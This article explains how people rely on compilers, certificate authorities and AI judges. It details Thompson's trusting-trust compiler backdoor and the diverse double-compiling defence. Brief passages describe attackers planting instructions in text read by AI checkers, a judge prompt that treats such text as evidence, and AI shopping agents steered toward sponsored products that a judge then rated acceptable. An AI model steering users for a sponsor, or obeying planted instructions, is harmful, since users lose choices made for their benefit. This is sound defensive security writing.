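# Compromised Verification Tools: Compiler Backdoors, Certificate Authority Breaches and AI Checkers

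## Why do people rely on compilers, certificates and AI models to check things for them?

A checker is any tool, organisation or AI model whose verdict people accept instead of checking for themselves. A compiler translates the readable text of a program into the form that a machine runs, and most people assume the translation is faithful. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, and browsers have relied on CAs since the 1990s. AI models are the newest checkers. Companies now use them to judge the work of other AI models, including agents that act on a user's behalf.

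A person might install a password manager, log in to her bank and ask an AI agent to buy her a pair of headphones. She cannot tell by looking whether the password manager matches its developers' published source code, whether the site in her browser is really her bank's, or whether the agent chose the headphones for her benefit or a sponsor's. She cannot read machine code, she has no direct contact with the bank's engineers, and she asked the agent because she did not want to compare headphones herself. She therefore relies on the compiler's output, the certificate authority's signature, and either the agent's own account of its choice or the verdict of a second AI model that checks it.

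### From source code to executable

People write and read a program as source code, which is translated into an executable that the computer runs. A one-line function in the language C, `int answer(void) { return 42; }`, typically becomes six bytes on an ordinary PC processor, B8 2A 00 00 00 C3. The 2A is 42 in base sixteen, and the other bytes make the processor store that number and return. An expert can check six bytes by hand, but nobody checks the many millions of bytes in a modern browser's executable that way.

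A compiler translates source code into the program that runs, so even a careful review of the source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translated it faithfully. Someone who downloads a ready-made executable also relies on the developers having built it from the source they published. She can avoid relying on the developers for this by compiling the program herself, but she still relies on the compiler.

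She could try to inspect the compiler, whose source code is often public. But the compiler is itself a program that somebody had to compile. Many compilers are self-hosting, which means their developers write them in the language they translate and use an older copy to build each new one. The current executable of such a compiler therefore descends from a line of earlier executables, back to a first version written in another language. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, used the standard example, the C compiler, in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He showed that a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone unauthorised access, can pass down that line while the source code stays clean.

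### Hashes and signatures

People check software and websites mainly with two cryptographic tools. One is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same result. The widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 64-digit value that begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital letter, the value begins 185f8db3. If the developers of the password manager publish the hash of their download, the user can compute the hash of her copy and compare the two. A match means that she has the same file they had, but not that they built it from the published source.

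An attacker who can swap a download can often also swap the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this by tying the hash to a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can then check the signature with the signer's public key. In a toy version of the signature scheme RSA, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To verify it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

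The toy is hopelessly weak, because anyone who splits 33 into 3 times 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which ordinary computers cannot feasibly split. (Real schemes also put the hash into a set format before signing it.)

A valid signature shows only that whoever holds the private key signed exactly these contents, which may still be false. That guarantee also depends on the hash function. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of web encryption by Clark and van Oorschot, points out that authorities sign the hash of a certificate, so an attacker who can make two certificates with the same hash can move a signature from the harmless one to the malicious one. Researchers did this with MD5, an older hash function, and produced a malicious certificate that carried a genuine authority's signature.

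### How a browser decides that a site is the bank

A certificate is a signed statement of which public key belongs to which website. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) set the format that the web uses. When the browser connects, the bank's server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser then checks the signature on the certificate, often through a chain of certificates. It starts with the keys of a limited number of authorities, which usually don't include the one that signed the bank's certificate. So the server also sends a certificate for that intermediate authority, signed by an authority whose key the browser already has.

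Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, sets out the browser's checks for a chain with one intermediate:

1. The authority that signed the bank's certificate has a certificate from a root authority that the browser trusts.
2. The signature on the intermediate's certificate verifies under the root's public key.
3. The signature on the bank's certificate verifies under the intermediate's public key.
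4. The bank's certificate has not expired.

The browser must also compare the name in the certificate with the name of the site. Software sometimes skips this step. Clark and van Oorschot cite a study in which 1,074 of 13,500 Android apps did so, which left them open to attack by anyone with a valid certificate for some other site.

The chain ends at a root certificate, which the root authority signed with its own key. Anyone can sign their own certificate, so that signature is not evidence of honesty. The browser accepts the root because it is on a list, called the root store, that the maker of the browser or operating system compiled. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), the value of each root to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it, and Google may remove or restrict authorities that break the rules. Other companies' lists differ. Purushothaman,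 Thompson and Abdou's *Certificate Root Stores* found 432 root certificates in Microsoft's store, 159 in Apple's and 158 in Mozilla's, and 247 of Microsoft's were in neither of the others. A user who wants to know whether a site is her bank therefore relies on a browser or operating-system maker's choice of authorities, which she has probably never looked at.

By default, the browser doesn't check whether an authority should be certifying this particular bank. An early standard for encrypted email let an authority certify only names beneath its own, so a company's authority could vouch only for that company's people. The web's standard makes such limits optional, so any accepted authority, anywhere in the world, could by default vouch for any website, and an attacker can target whichever one has the worst security. Treitz calls each of the hundreds of root authorities a single point of failure.

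The risk of a breach grows with the number of authorities. If, for illustration, each of 150 authorities had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14 per cent. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained certificates for sites that had never been its customers. Browser makers have since added defences in addition to the certificate chain.

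### Did the agent choose for the user's benefit?

The headphones are a harder case. The user has some reason to wonder about sponsors, since OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026), but she can't rely on noticing bias herself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Among those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 per cent picked one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3 per cent of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

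An AI checker is an AI model that people use to judge, monitor or audit another AI system. It reads a record of what that system did and returns a score, a preference or a written critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a newer kind that also uses software tools to gather its own evidence. A checker's instructions can be close to the user's own question. For example, a prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes the line "Did the agent faithfully serve the request and stay within permitted scope?"

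The record of a conversation may not contain enough information to check an AI shopping assistant's recommendation. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) observes that shopping has no single "right" product, and Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives a worked example with simulated shoppers. Headphone A is better on a feature the assistant never mentions, headphone B is more comfortable, and the two tie on battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers both truthfully answer "comfort", and both get B. For the shopper who cares mostly about comfort, B scores 0.801 on Li's scale of usefulness and A scores 0.530. The other shopper cares mostly about the unmentioned feature, so A scores 0.760 and B 0.525. Because the two conversations are identical word for word, no checker, human or AI, could tell from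 the transcript which shopper got the wrong headphones.

A compiler either translates a program correctly or it doesn't, and a key either belongs to the bank or it doesn't. But whether an AI model acts for the user's benefit depends on facts about the user that perhaps nobody has written down.

### Three ways for a checker to fail

Checkers can fail in three ways, depending on who controls them, and each calls for a different defence. A checker can make a mistake while its owners run it in good faith, an outsider can take it over, or the company that makes or runs it can turn it against the user.

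Honest mistakes are common. Thompson called an accidental mistranslation by a compiler a bug and a deliberate one a Trojan horse. Certificate authorities make mistakes too. In 2001 one issued two certificates to someone posing as a Microsoft employee. An outsider deceived the authority, but it kept control of its keys and staff, so the failure was one of judgement. CERT/CC's *Multiple SSL certificate authorities use predefined email addresses* (2015) warned that several authorities would issue a certificate to anyone who controlled certain email addresses at a domain. At Microsoft's webmail service, a member of the public could register an address that one authority accepted as proof. Authorities can also make mistakes when they vouch for other authorities. According to an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Google told the Japanese authority SECOM in August 2026 that one new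 SECOM certificate had extended Chrome's trust to authorities run by a different organisation without prior authorisation.

A checker's past record is no longer a guide to its reliability once an outsider has taken it over. Someone who steals a certificate authority's signing key, or replaces a compiler's executable on a build server, can produce false verdicts on demand. Attackers can also plant instructions in the text that an AI checker reads, which the system under review may have written or collected. To counter this, the judge's prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* labels the surrounding material as evidence, not as new instructions.

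The third failure is the hardest to guard against, because the supplier already controls the tool. Thompson described what a compiler's own author could do. The certificate authority Trustwave admitted issuing a certificate for intercepting encrypted traffic on a private network, against the rules for authorities, and later revoked it. A government could also compel an authority to issue a false certificate. In the shopping case, one company might supply both the agent and its checker, and earn money when the user buys the sponsored headphones.

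A mistake, a break-in at the supplier and misconduct by the supplier can all look the same to the user, with a valid signature and no browser warning. They need different defences. A second, independently built checker helps a good deal against mistakes. Better security at the supplier keeps intruders out but doesn't protect users from the supplier itself.

A bad checker can also leave a user worse off than no checker. Without one, she might hesitate, telephone the bank or read a few reviews, but a false pass removes her reason to do so. Suppose she falls for a share *a* of bad cases unaided and a share *b* of those the checker has passed, and the checker catches a share *c* of all bad cases. If she heeds every warning, the checker reduces harm only when (1 − *c*) × *b* is smaller than *a*. To use invented figures, if she falls for 20 per cent of bad cases unaided and 90 per cent after a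 pass, a checker that catches half of them raises the share she falls for from 20 per cent to 45 per cent. It would have to catch more than about 78 per cent to reduce harm. (This ignores the good cases, where a pass saves her time and worry.) An intruder or dishonest supplier who controls the checker can do much more harm by choosing which bad cases it passes, because *c* is zero for those cases even if the checker's average is high.

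Li's test includes a small example of how a passing rating could mislead. An AI model was explicitly told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The same model then made the recommendation in a separate run, without those instructions or any information about the sponsor. A milder instruction, which only mentioned the platform's commercial interest, changed no choices. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the steered conversations and rated the final recommendation consistent with the visible evidence in all of them, including five in which the simulated shopper had lost noticeably by the choice. The same judge marked all 20 as failing on a separate question, whether the conversation had covered the relevant trade-off. A shopper who saw only the first rating would have had no warning. Li used no human shoppers, so it is unclear how much such a rating would reassure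 a real one. Consumers do still have doubts that a rating might ease. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026), in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, reported that most consumers verify an assistant's recommendations before they buy, especially when the purchase is expensive or concerns their health.

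## How can a compiler hide a backdoor that its source code does not show?

A self-hosting compiler compiles its own source code, so Thompson's backdoor could remain in the compiler after someone deleted it from the source. An altered compiler can add a backdoor to another program and the same tampering to its own next version. This is called a trusting-trust attack, after Thompson's lecture, although two US Air Force officers had described the idea nine years earlier.

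### The Air Force review of Multics

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one large computer. The Air Force wanted its manufacturer, Honeywell, to make it more secure, but Honeywell replied that Multics was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then attacked the system to show that it wasn't.

The backdoors that Karger and Schell (1974) planted in Multics were small changes to the system's executables. Nobody can see such a change by reading the source code, but it disappears when someone recompiles the program, so a customer who has the source can clean the system by rebuilding all of it. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* also describes a backdoor that would survive a complete rebuild. Most of the core of Multics was written in PL/1, and so was the PL/1 compiler. An intruder could alter the compiler so that it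 inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled part of that core, and reinserted its own alteration whenever it compiled itself. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, which had come to less than $4,000. They added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a nominal sum.

Karger and Schell described this attack without carrying it out, but they did test whether a manufacturer would ship a simpler backdoor to its customers. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall planting a harmless one on the MIT machine where Multics was being developed. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after their original report came out, although the report contained a hint. It was discovered only because it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.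 The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system itself, but a backdoor in the compiler would have defeated that precaution.

Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked his readers for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy of their report.

### A program that prints its own text

Thompson gave the lecture in October 1983, when he received the Turing Award, and published it in August 1984. He built up the attack in three steps. The first, which seems unrelated to security, is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code.

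The obvious attempt fails. A program that prints a piece of text has to contain that text, so the text would have to contain itself, along with the instruction to print it, and so on without end. The way out is to store the text once and use it twice. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives an example in the language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
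```

The first half stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`, with `%r` marking the slot where the quoted template belongs. The second half fills that slot with `s`, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (In a Python template, `%%` produces a single percent sign.) The program prints `s=`, then the quoted template, then `;print(s%s)`, reproducing itself character for character.

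Thompson needed two properties of such programs. Another program can easily write one, and a self-printing program can carry any amount of extra material, which it prints along with the rest. For instance, this version also prints itself, greeting included:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s) # hello';print(s%s) # hello
```

The greeting could just as well be the code for a backdoor.

### What a compiler can "learn"

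The second step concerns knowledge that exists only in the executable. In a C program, people write the two characters `\n` to mean the start of a new line, and the compiler has to replace them with the newline's numerical code, which is 10. In a C compiler that is itself in C, the line that does this can read:

```
if (c == 'n') c = '\n';
```

This seemingly circular definition of `\n` as `\n` works because the executable that translates the line already contains the number 10. Before such an executable existed, somebody had to write `c = 10`, compile the compiler, install the result, and only then replace the 10 in the source with `\n`. From then on, every new executable of the compiler contains the number, even though that line of its source no longer does. Thompson, who used the code for a vertical tab as his example, called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

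Now suppose the first programmer had typed 11 by mistake and then tidied up the source in the same way. Every later compiler would turn `\n` into 11, including the `\n` in its own source, and so would pass the mistake on. Its source code would be identical to that of a correct compiler. People would soon notice that their new lines were wrong, but a backdoor that affects one program, and only when someone types a particular password, is much harder to notice.

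### A compiler that recognises itself

In the third step, Thompson altered the C compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program, which checks people's passwords. He also altered it to detect when it was compiling its own source code and insert the code for both alterations, using the self-printing trick.

Ken Thompson kept the code for his compiler backdoor for almost fifty years. At a conference in March 2023, he said that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the language Go, saw the recording, asked Thompson for the code, and ran it in an emulator of 1970s Unix. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them. It applies simple text substitution to each line of source code as the compiler reads it. This surprised Cox, who had expected the backdoor to work deep inside the compiler.

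The target in the login program is the line `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which encrypts the password that the user has typed. The altered compiler adds some code to the end of that line. If the password is "codenih", the added code skips to the end of the two encrypted passwords that the program is about to compare, so the comparison succeeds. (The "nih" stands for "not invented here".)

To recognise the compiler's source, the code looks for three lines in order, because one of them is too common to identify the compiler by itself. After the second line, it inserts a call to the substitution code. After the third, it inserts a call to a routine that writes out the full text of the alteration. Much like the Python program, this routine stores the text as a list of numbers and goes through the list repeatedly, sometimes printing it as text and sometimes as the numbers themselves.

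Cox first made the changes by hand in a copy of the compiler's source, and then compiled both versions. He got these sizes:

| Source code | Compiler that translated it | Size of the resulting compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Altered | Clean | 12,918 bytes |
| Clean | Altered | 12,918 bytes |

The altered compiler turned clean source code into another altered compiler. The two executables at first differed in six bytes, but only because each contained the name of its source file, and they were identical after one more round of compiling. Cox then installed the altered compiler and used it to rebuild the compiler and the login program from clean source. He logged in as root, the account with full control of the machine, using the password "codenih".

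### Why reading and recompiling find nothing

The source code of the compiler and the login program contains no backdoor, so reviewing it will not reveal one. The compiler also has an option that prints the text after its first stage of processing, which is where the substitution happens. Thompson wrote his code to do nothing when this option is on, so the printout does not show the substitution either.

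Recompiling is more misleading, because it looks like a test. Let C(S) be the executable that a compiler C produces from source code S. If C is the clean compiler and S is its source, then C(S) = C, so the compiler reproduces itself exactly. But Cox's altered compiler, E, also satisfies E(S) = E, with the same clean S. A user who reviews S, rebuilds her compiler from it and gets back the same file could easily take this as proof that her compiler matches the source. She has learned only that her compiler reproduces itself from S, which both the clean and the altered compilers do.

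Only the executable contains evidence of the backdoor. Cox's altered compiler is 2,194 bytes, or about a fifth, larger than the clean one, which anyone with both files would notice. A user with only the altered file would not know that the clean one is 10,724 bytes. She could list the function names in the executable or read its machine code, although reading a modern compiler's code would take much more work than reading 13 kilobytes. The tools she used would also have been compiled, so a compromised compiler could have altered them too.

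### What happened at Bell Labs

Around 1975, Thompson let another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, take the altered compiler. (Cox dates the surviving code to between June 1974 and June 1975, most likely early 1975.) The group was developing the Programmer's Workbench, or PWB, a version of Unix for use across the company. Thompson told the 2023 audience that he had got somebody to "steal" the compiler from him in a controlled way, and then tracked whether they found the backdoor.

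PWB had little choice about taking the executable. Dennis Ritchie, who created C, kept adding features to the language and then using them in the compiler's own source code, so an old compiler often couldn't translate the new source. John Mashey, a member of the group, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018) that they therefore fetched the source and the executable together. As with `\n`, only an executable that already had the new feature could compile the new source, and the only such executable came from Thompson's machine.

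A bug exposed the backdoor. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, Thompson (2021) wrote that PWB recompiled the compiler and found it one byte larger, then recompiled it again and found another extra byte. After that they "played with it" until the self-copying broke. The extra byte was Thompson's own mistake. According to Cox, it was a zero that the code added to its stored text on every rebuild. Unix at the time rounded executables up to an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes on every second rebuild. Thompson didn't keep the faulty version, and the code that Cox ran doesn't grow.

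At least some of the PWB group probably learned what they had been running, although Thompson said in 2023 that they ended the copying without finding the cause. In 2021 he had written only that he wasn't sure. Mashey has always told it differently. Plotnick (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, reproduces a message that Mashey posted in November 1982, a year before the lecture. In it, Mashey said that the first clue was a function name in the executable that never appeared in the source, and that probably nobody would have worked out the rest if Thompson hadn't left everything on his own machine. In the oral history he adds that he went to that machine himself and found the code. Linderman (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, remembers that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names in the executable, possibly because of the extra byte. If so, the two stories are compatible. Mashey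 is the better witness to what PWB knew, because he was in the group and first wrote about it within about eight years.

Ritchie and Thompson also remember the end of the episode slightly differently. Ritchie (1982), in *Joy of reproduction*, wrote that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied the executable from another system. None of these witnesses describes finding the backdoor by reading the compiler's source. The clues were a file that grew and a name that shouldn't have been there, and Thompson could have avoided both with a little more care.

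The backdoor is rumoured to have escaped from Bell Labs. The *back door* entry in the Jargon File, Eric S. Raymond's glossary of hacker slang, repeats two reports that the altered login program reached the engineering firm BBN, and that someone using the name "kt" logged in there over the network late one night. Cox asked Thompson about this, and Thompson said that it could not have got to BBN. The code is also inconsistent with the story, because it accepts the magic password only for an existing account and does not create a "kt" account. This assumes that the version PWB took treated logins in the same way as the surviving code, which agrees with Ritchie's description from 1982. Ritchie also promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained such a backdoor, though he admitted to "considerable temptation", since the National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that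 time.

The source code eventually became public. Ritchie gave a collection of old tapes to a Unix archive in 1997, and the archive published the full set in July 2023, including Thompson's file, which nobody had noticed.

### Can you trust only what you wrote yourself?

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said that no amount of checking the source code would help, and that he could equally well have attacked an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, where a backdoor would be even harder to detect.

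Nobody can follow the rule literally, because even a programmer who writes her own compiler needs a processor that someone else made. The lecture's subtitle suggests, more mildly, that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, which is roughly what most users do. But even if those people are honest, an intruder could alter the compiler without their knowledge, which is the attack Karger and Schell had in mind.

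Thompson's demonstration supports only the narrower conclusion that reviewing source code cannot rule out a backdoor in the executable, even if the reviewer rebuilds it with the same compiler. The attack depends on an unbroken line of altered compilers, each building the next. If someone compiles the clean source with a compiler from outside that line, the new executable won't contain the backdoor, whoever wrote the source. In Ritchie's version of the PWB story, copying an executable from another system was enough to break that line.

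Cox wrote a small trusting-trust attack for the current Go compiler, which is self-hosting. After he restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler with the altered executable, a program that should have printed "hello, world" printed "backdoored!". Go is therefore open to the attack if people only ever rebuild the compiler with the copy they have. But the Go team makes sure that an earlier release can always build the next one, back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C, so anyone can start there and work forward to the current executable. Cox says this leaves a backdoor no place to hide, which seems slightly too strong because a doctored C compiler could in principle infect Go 1.4. However, it would have to recognise Go 1.4 to do so, and each person who repeats the process can pick a different C compiler.

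*Bootstrapping a C compiler* (Fisher, 2018) proposes rebuilding the stack of compilers beneath a modern one from the bottom, since the stack is tall but finite. The first program would only turn hexadecimal digits into the bytes they stand for, so a person could write it directly in machine code. Each program would then help to build a slightly more capable one. One would still have to trust the processor. Diverse double-compiling, a test Wheeler describes in *trusting trust*, takes less work and uses a second compiler to check the first.

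The attack is also fragile, though the lecture doesn't dwell on this. Thompson's code recognises the login program by an exact match on 21 characters in one line of its source. If Ritchie had renamed a variable in that line, the next login program would have had no backdoor, and a similar edit to one of the three lines in the compiler would have stopped the copying at the next rebuild. A more sophisticated attacker could match patterns less literally, but a backdoor meant to last for years would still have to survive changes to the compiler that its author can't foresee.

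Cox doubts that many attackers need to go to this trouble, because he sees far easier ways to attack people through the software they install. Hardly anyone checks whether downloaded executables match the published source, even for open-source systems such as Linux, and programmers routinely run strangers' code without reading it.

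## Can a second compiler expose the backdoor?

A second compiler can expose a trusting-trust attack if it does not contain the same backdoor. In diverse double-compiling (DDC), a tester uses the second compiler to rebuild the first one from its source code and compares the result with the original bit for bit.

Henry Spencer, a programmer, sketched the idea online in 1998. David A. Wheeler, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, named it and tried it out in his 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. His 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, extended the test to more kinds of compiler and proved the conditions under which it works.

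Others had already suggested compiling a compiler's source with a second compiler to remove a backdoor. According to Wheeler, none of them noticed that the result could be identical to the original executable. This matters because a computer can check whether two files are identical, but no general method can decide whether two different executables behave alike. One person can therefore test the compiler that everybody else already uses, whereas the earlier proposals required each user to rebuild it.

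### The two stages

The test involves two executables and two pieces of source code:

- **A** is the compiler under test, an executable that may contain a backdoor.
- **S** is the source code that A supposedly came from.
- **P** is the source code of A's parent, which is the compiler that supposedly translated S into A.
- **T** is the trusted compiler, an executable from somewhere else that can translate P.

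P is often an older version of S. Many developers compile a new compiler with itself before releasing it, in which case P and S are the same.

As before, C(S) is the executable that a compiler C produces from source S. The procedure is:

```
stage 1 = T(P)
stage 2 = (stage 1)(S)
```

The tester then compares stage 2 with A. Wheeler recommends first repeating A's official build as a control, to check that it produces A. If the official build produces a different file, some setting or input has changed, and DDC would probably fail for the same reason.

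Cox's clean and altered versions of the old Unix compiler can serve as an example. Suppose someone has an unrelated compiler T that can compile this old form of C, and that P and S are the same.

| Step | If A is clean | If A is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild A with itself, A(S) | Same file as A | Same file as A |
| Stage 1, T(S) | A working compiler of some other size | The same working compiler |
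| Stage 2, (stage 1)(S) | The clean 10,724-byte compiler | The clean 10,724-byte compiler |
| Compare stage 2 with A | Match | Mismatch, since A has 12,918 bytes |

Neither stage uses A, so A's backdoor cannot copy itself. Stage 2 is therefore the clean compiler in both columns, and a user who had only the altered file now has a clean one to compare it with.

### Why the two compilers can write different code

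People who first hear of DDC often object that two compilers hardly ever produce the same machine code. Several readers raised this objection in the comments on *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier on Security, 2006), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier explaining the method. One withdrew it after another reader went through the steps again.

The objection would be right if the tester compared A with stage 1. T chooses instructions in its own way, so stage 1 will usually look nothing like A. But stage 1 is a translation of P and should behave as P specifies. Wheeler's example is a short C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two good compilers will turn it into different executables that both print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another executable. Stage 1 and A's real parent are different translations of P, so they should produce the same output from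 the same input, S. T can even produce code for a different type of processor from the one A runs on.

This requires the compiler that P describes to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. T doesn't have to be deterministic and could make random choices while translating P, as long as every possible result was a correct translation.

### What "trusted" means

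Wheeler calls T trusted if there is good reason to believe it has no backdoor that would affect this test. T can still be slow, buggy, or even malicious in other ways. If T inserts a backdoor into login programs but leaves compilers alone, stage 1 is still a faithful translation of P and the test works. If T recognises P and inserts a backdoor that differs from A's, stage 2 will differ from A, which alerts the tester. DDC misses the attack only if T's tampering makes stage 2 identical to A.

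An attacker would therefore have to put matching backdoors into both compilers, usually without knowing which second compiler the tester will pick. The tester can choose it after the attack and repeat the test with several others. Schneier notes that at least one compiler must be free of the backdoor, but the tester doesn't have to know beforehand which one.

Two compilers with different names may still have a common ancestor. If A's developers used an infected compiler decades ago, and T's developers built their first version with it, both compilers could have inherited the backdoor. Wheeler would ideally choose a T that no version of A or its parent has ever compiled. He also suggests using a compiler from before A existed, running the test on a different operating system and processor, or rewriting parts of the source so that it would not trigger a backdoor. A tester could even write a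 small compiler and keep it secret. It would have to compile only one program, and it could be slow.

T may be too slow or too limited for daily work. Wheeler also points out that using T for everything would just move the problem, because everyone would then depend completely on T. With DDC, an attacker has to compromise both T and the compiler being tested.

### What the three proofs show

Wheeler stated the argument in formal logic and used a program called Prover9 to find the proofs. A second program, Ivy, checked every step. The slides for his 2009 dissertation defence, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, give the number of assumptions and steps in each proof.

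The first proof has five assumptions and 19 steps. It shows that if stage 2 is identical to A, then A corresponds exactly to S, meaning it does what S specifies and nothing else. Three of the assumptions are definitions. The other two are that T translates P accurately, and that P describes a compiler that translates S accurately. Since T translates P accurately, stage 1 is a faithful version of P. Stage 1 therefore translates S accurately, which makes stage 2 a faithful version of S. If A is identical to stage 2, then A is also a faithful version of S.

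That result would be of little use if compilers without backdoors never passed the test. The second proof, with nine assumptions and 30 steps, shows that A and stage 2 will match if nobody has tampered with anything. It assumes that A was compiled from S by a parent executable that was faithful to P, and that T translates P accurately. It also assumes that the compiler described by P gives the same output for S every time and on every machine involved. If A and stage 2 differ, at least one of the nine assumptions must be false, but the proof doesn't identify which one, so the cause might be a backdoor in A or a different folder name.

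The third proof has three assumptions and ten steps, and it supports one assumption of the second proof. It shows that if an earlier "grandparent" compiler translated P accurately, the parent executable was faithful to P. Wheeler kept this proof separate because someone could have translated P by hand, without a grandparent compiler.

There is little reason to doubt the logic of the proofs, but they assume that T translates P accurately and do not establish this for any real compiler. Wheeler likewise compares a successful DDC test to proof in a court of law more than to proof in mathematics. Each further test with a different T strengthens the case.

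### Do independent compilers fail together?

A second compiler might share the faults of the first if programmers tend to make the same mistakes, as an experiment on N-version programming suggests. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with a million inputs, and found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

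Wheeler gives two reasons why the result doesn't undermine DDC. First, DDC looks for a deliberate attack. Two teams may well misread the same difficult paragraph of a specification, but they won't both write a self-copying backdoor by accident. Second, Knight and Leveson asked whether programs agreed on every input they might receive, whereas only one pair of inputs, P and S, matters in DDC.

He accepts that the result applies in one case. Both compilers might accidentally mistranslate P or S in the same way, and DDC would then report a match. He thinks this is rare, since developers usually test a mature compiler on its own source, and it would be an ordinary bug rather than a trusting-trust attack. His argument seems right if the attacker has reached only one compiler, but it is less reassuring if they have reached several popular ones, because the faults those compilers share would then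 be deliberate.

### The demonstrations

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard. His trusted compiler was GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems. He had built the copy of tcc himself and had good reason to think it was clean, but stage 2 did not match it. After a long search, he found two ordinary defects in tcc.

One difference came from how tcc stores small numbers. On PC processors, an instruction can hold a number between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. To see whether a number fits, tcc cuts it down to its last byte, expands it again and checks that it hasn't changed. For example, −36 is FFFFFFDC in base sixteen, and its last byte is DC. A correct compiler treats that byte as a negative number and expands it back to FFFFFFDC, but a bug in tcc made it expand DC to 000000DC. So when tcc compiled its own source, the check didn't work in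 the resulting compiler, which used six-byte instructions where three bytes would have been enough. The check worked when GCC compiled the same source. The longer and shorter instructions did the same thing, but the files were different. Wheeler tracked the bug down before discovering that it was already on Bellard's list of things to fix.

The second defect involved a ten-byte number type that tcc stores in twelve bytes. The source never set the last two bytes, so they contained whatever was already in memory. For the number zero, one version of tcc wrote twelve zero bytes, and the other wrote eleven zero bytes followed by C9.

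Wheeler worked around both defects, and the files then matched. For the original version of tcc, he treated the corrected version as its parent, read the few lines that differed, and compiled again. The episode shows that DDC can find bugs that other tests miss, and that a mismatch can cause a lot of work even when there has been no attack.

Neither tcc nor GCC contained a known backdoor, so a member of Wheeler's dissertation committee asked him to try DDC on a malicious compiler. He used a pair of small Lisp compilers by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both produced the same code for a program that calculates factorials. Both could also reproduce themselves from the correct source, so rebuilding them did not expose the corruption. But when they compiled a small login program, the correct compiler's version returned "this is the correct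 login" and the corrupted compiler's version returned "this is the incorrect login".

With an existing Lisp system as the trusted compiler, stage 2 was identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. The differences included code that checked for the login program, which a correct compiler does not need. The test clearly succeeded, but the case was easy because the compilers were tiny and Wheeler knew in advance which one was bad.

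GCC was a much larger test. Wheeler had hoped to check the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. A colleague, Aaron Hatcher, tried to recreate that copy with help from an engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler therefore built and tested his own copy of GCC's C compiler, version 3.0.4. He chose an Intel compiler as the trusted one because it had seemed reliable in early tests and supported many of GCC's additions to C, which made it more likely to compile GCC's source. It also came from a separate company, which made a shared backdoor less likely, but Wheeler noted that this didn't matter for an experiment about whether DDC works on large compilers. He picked an old version of GCC partly because Intel's compiler gave error messages on the three newer ones he tried.

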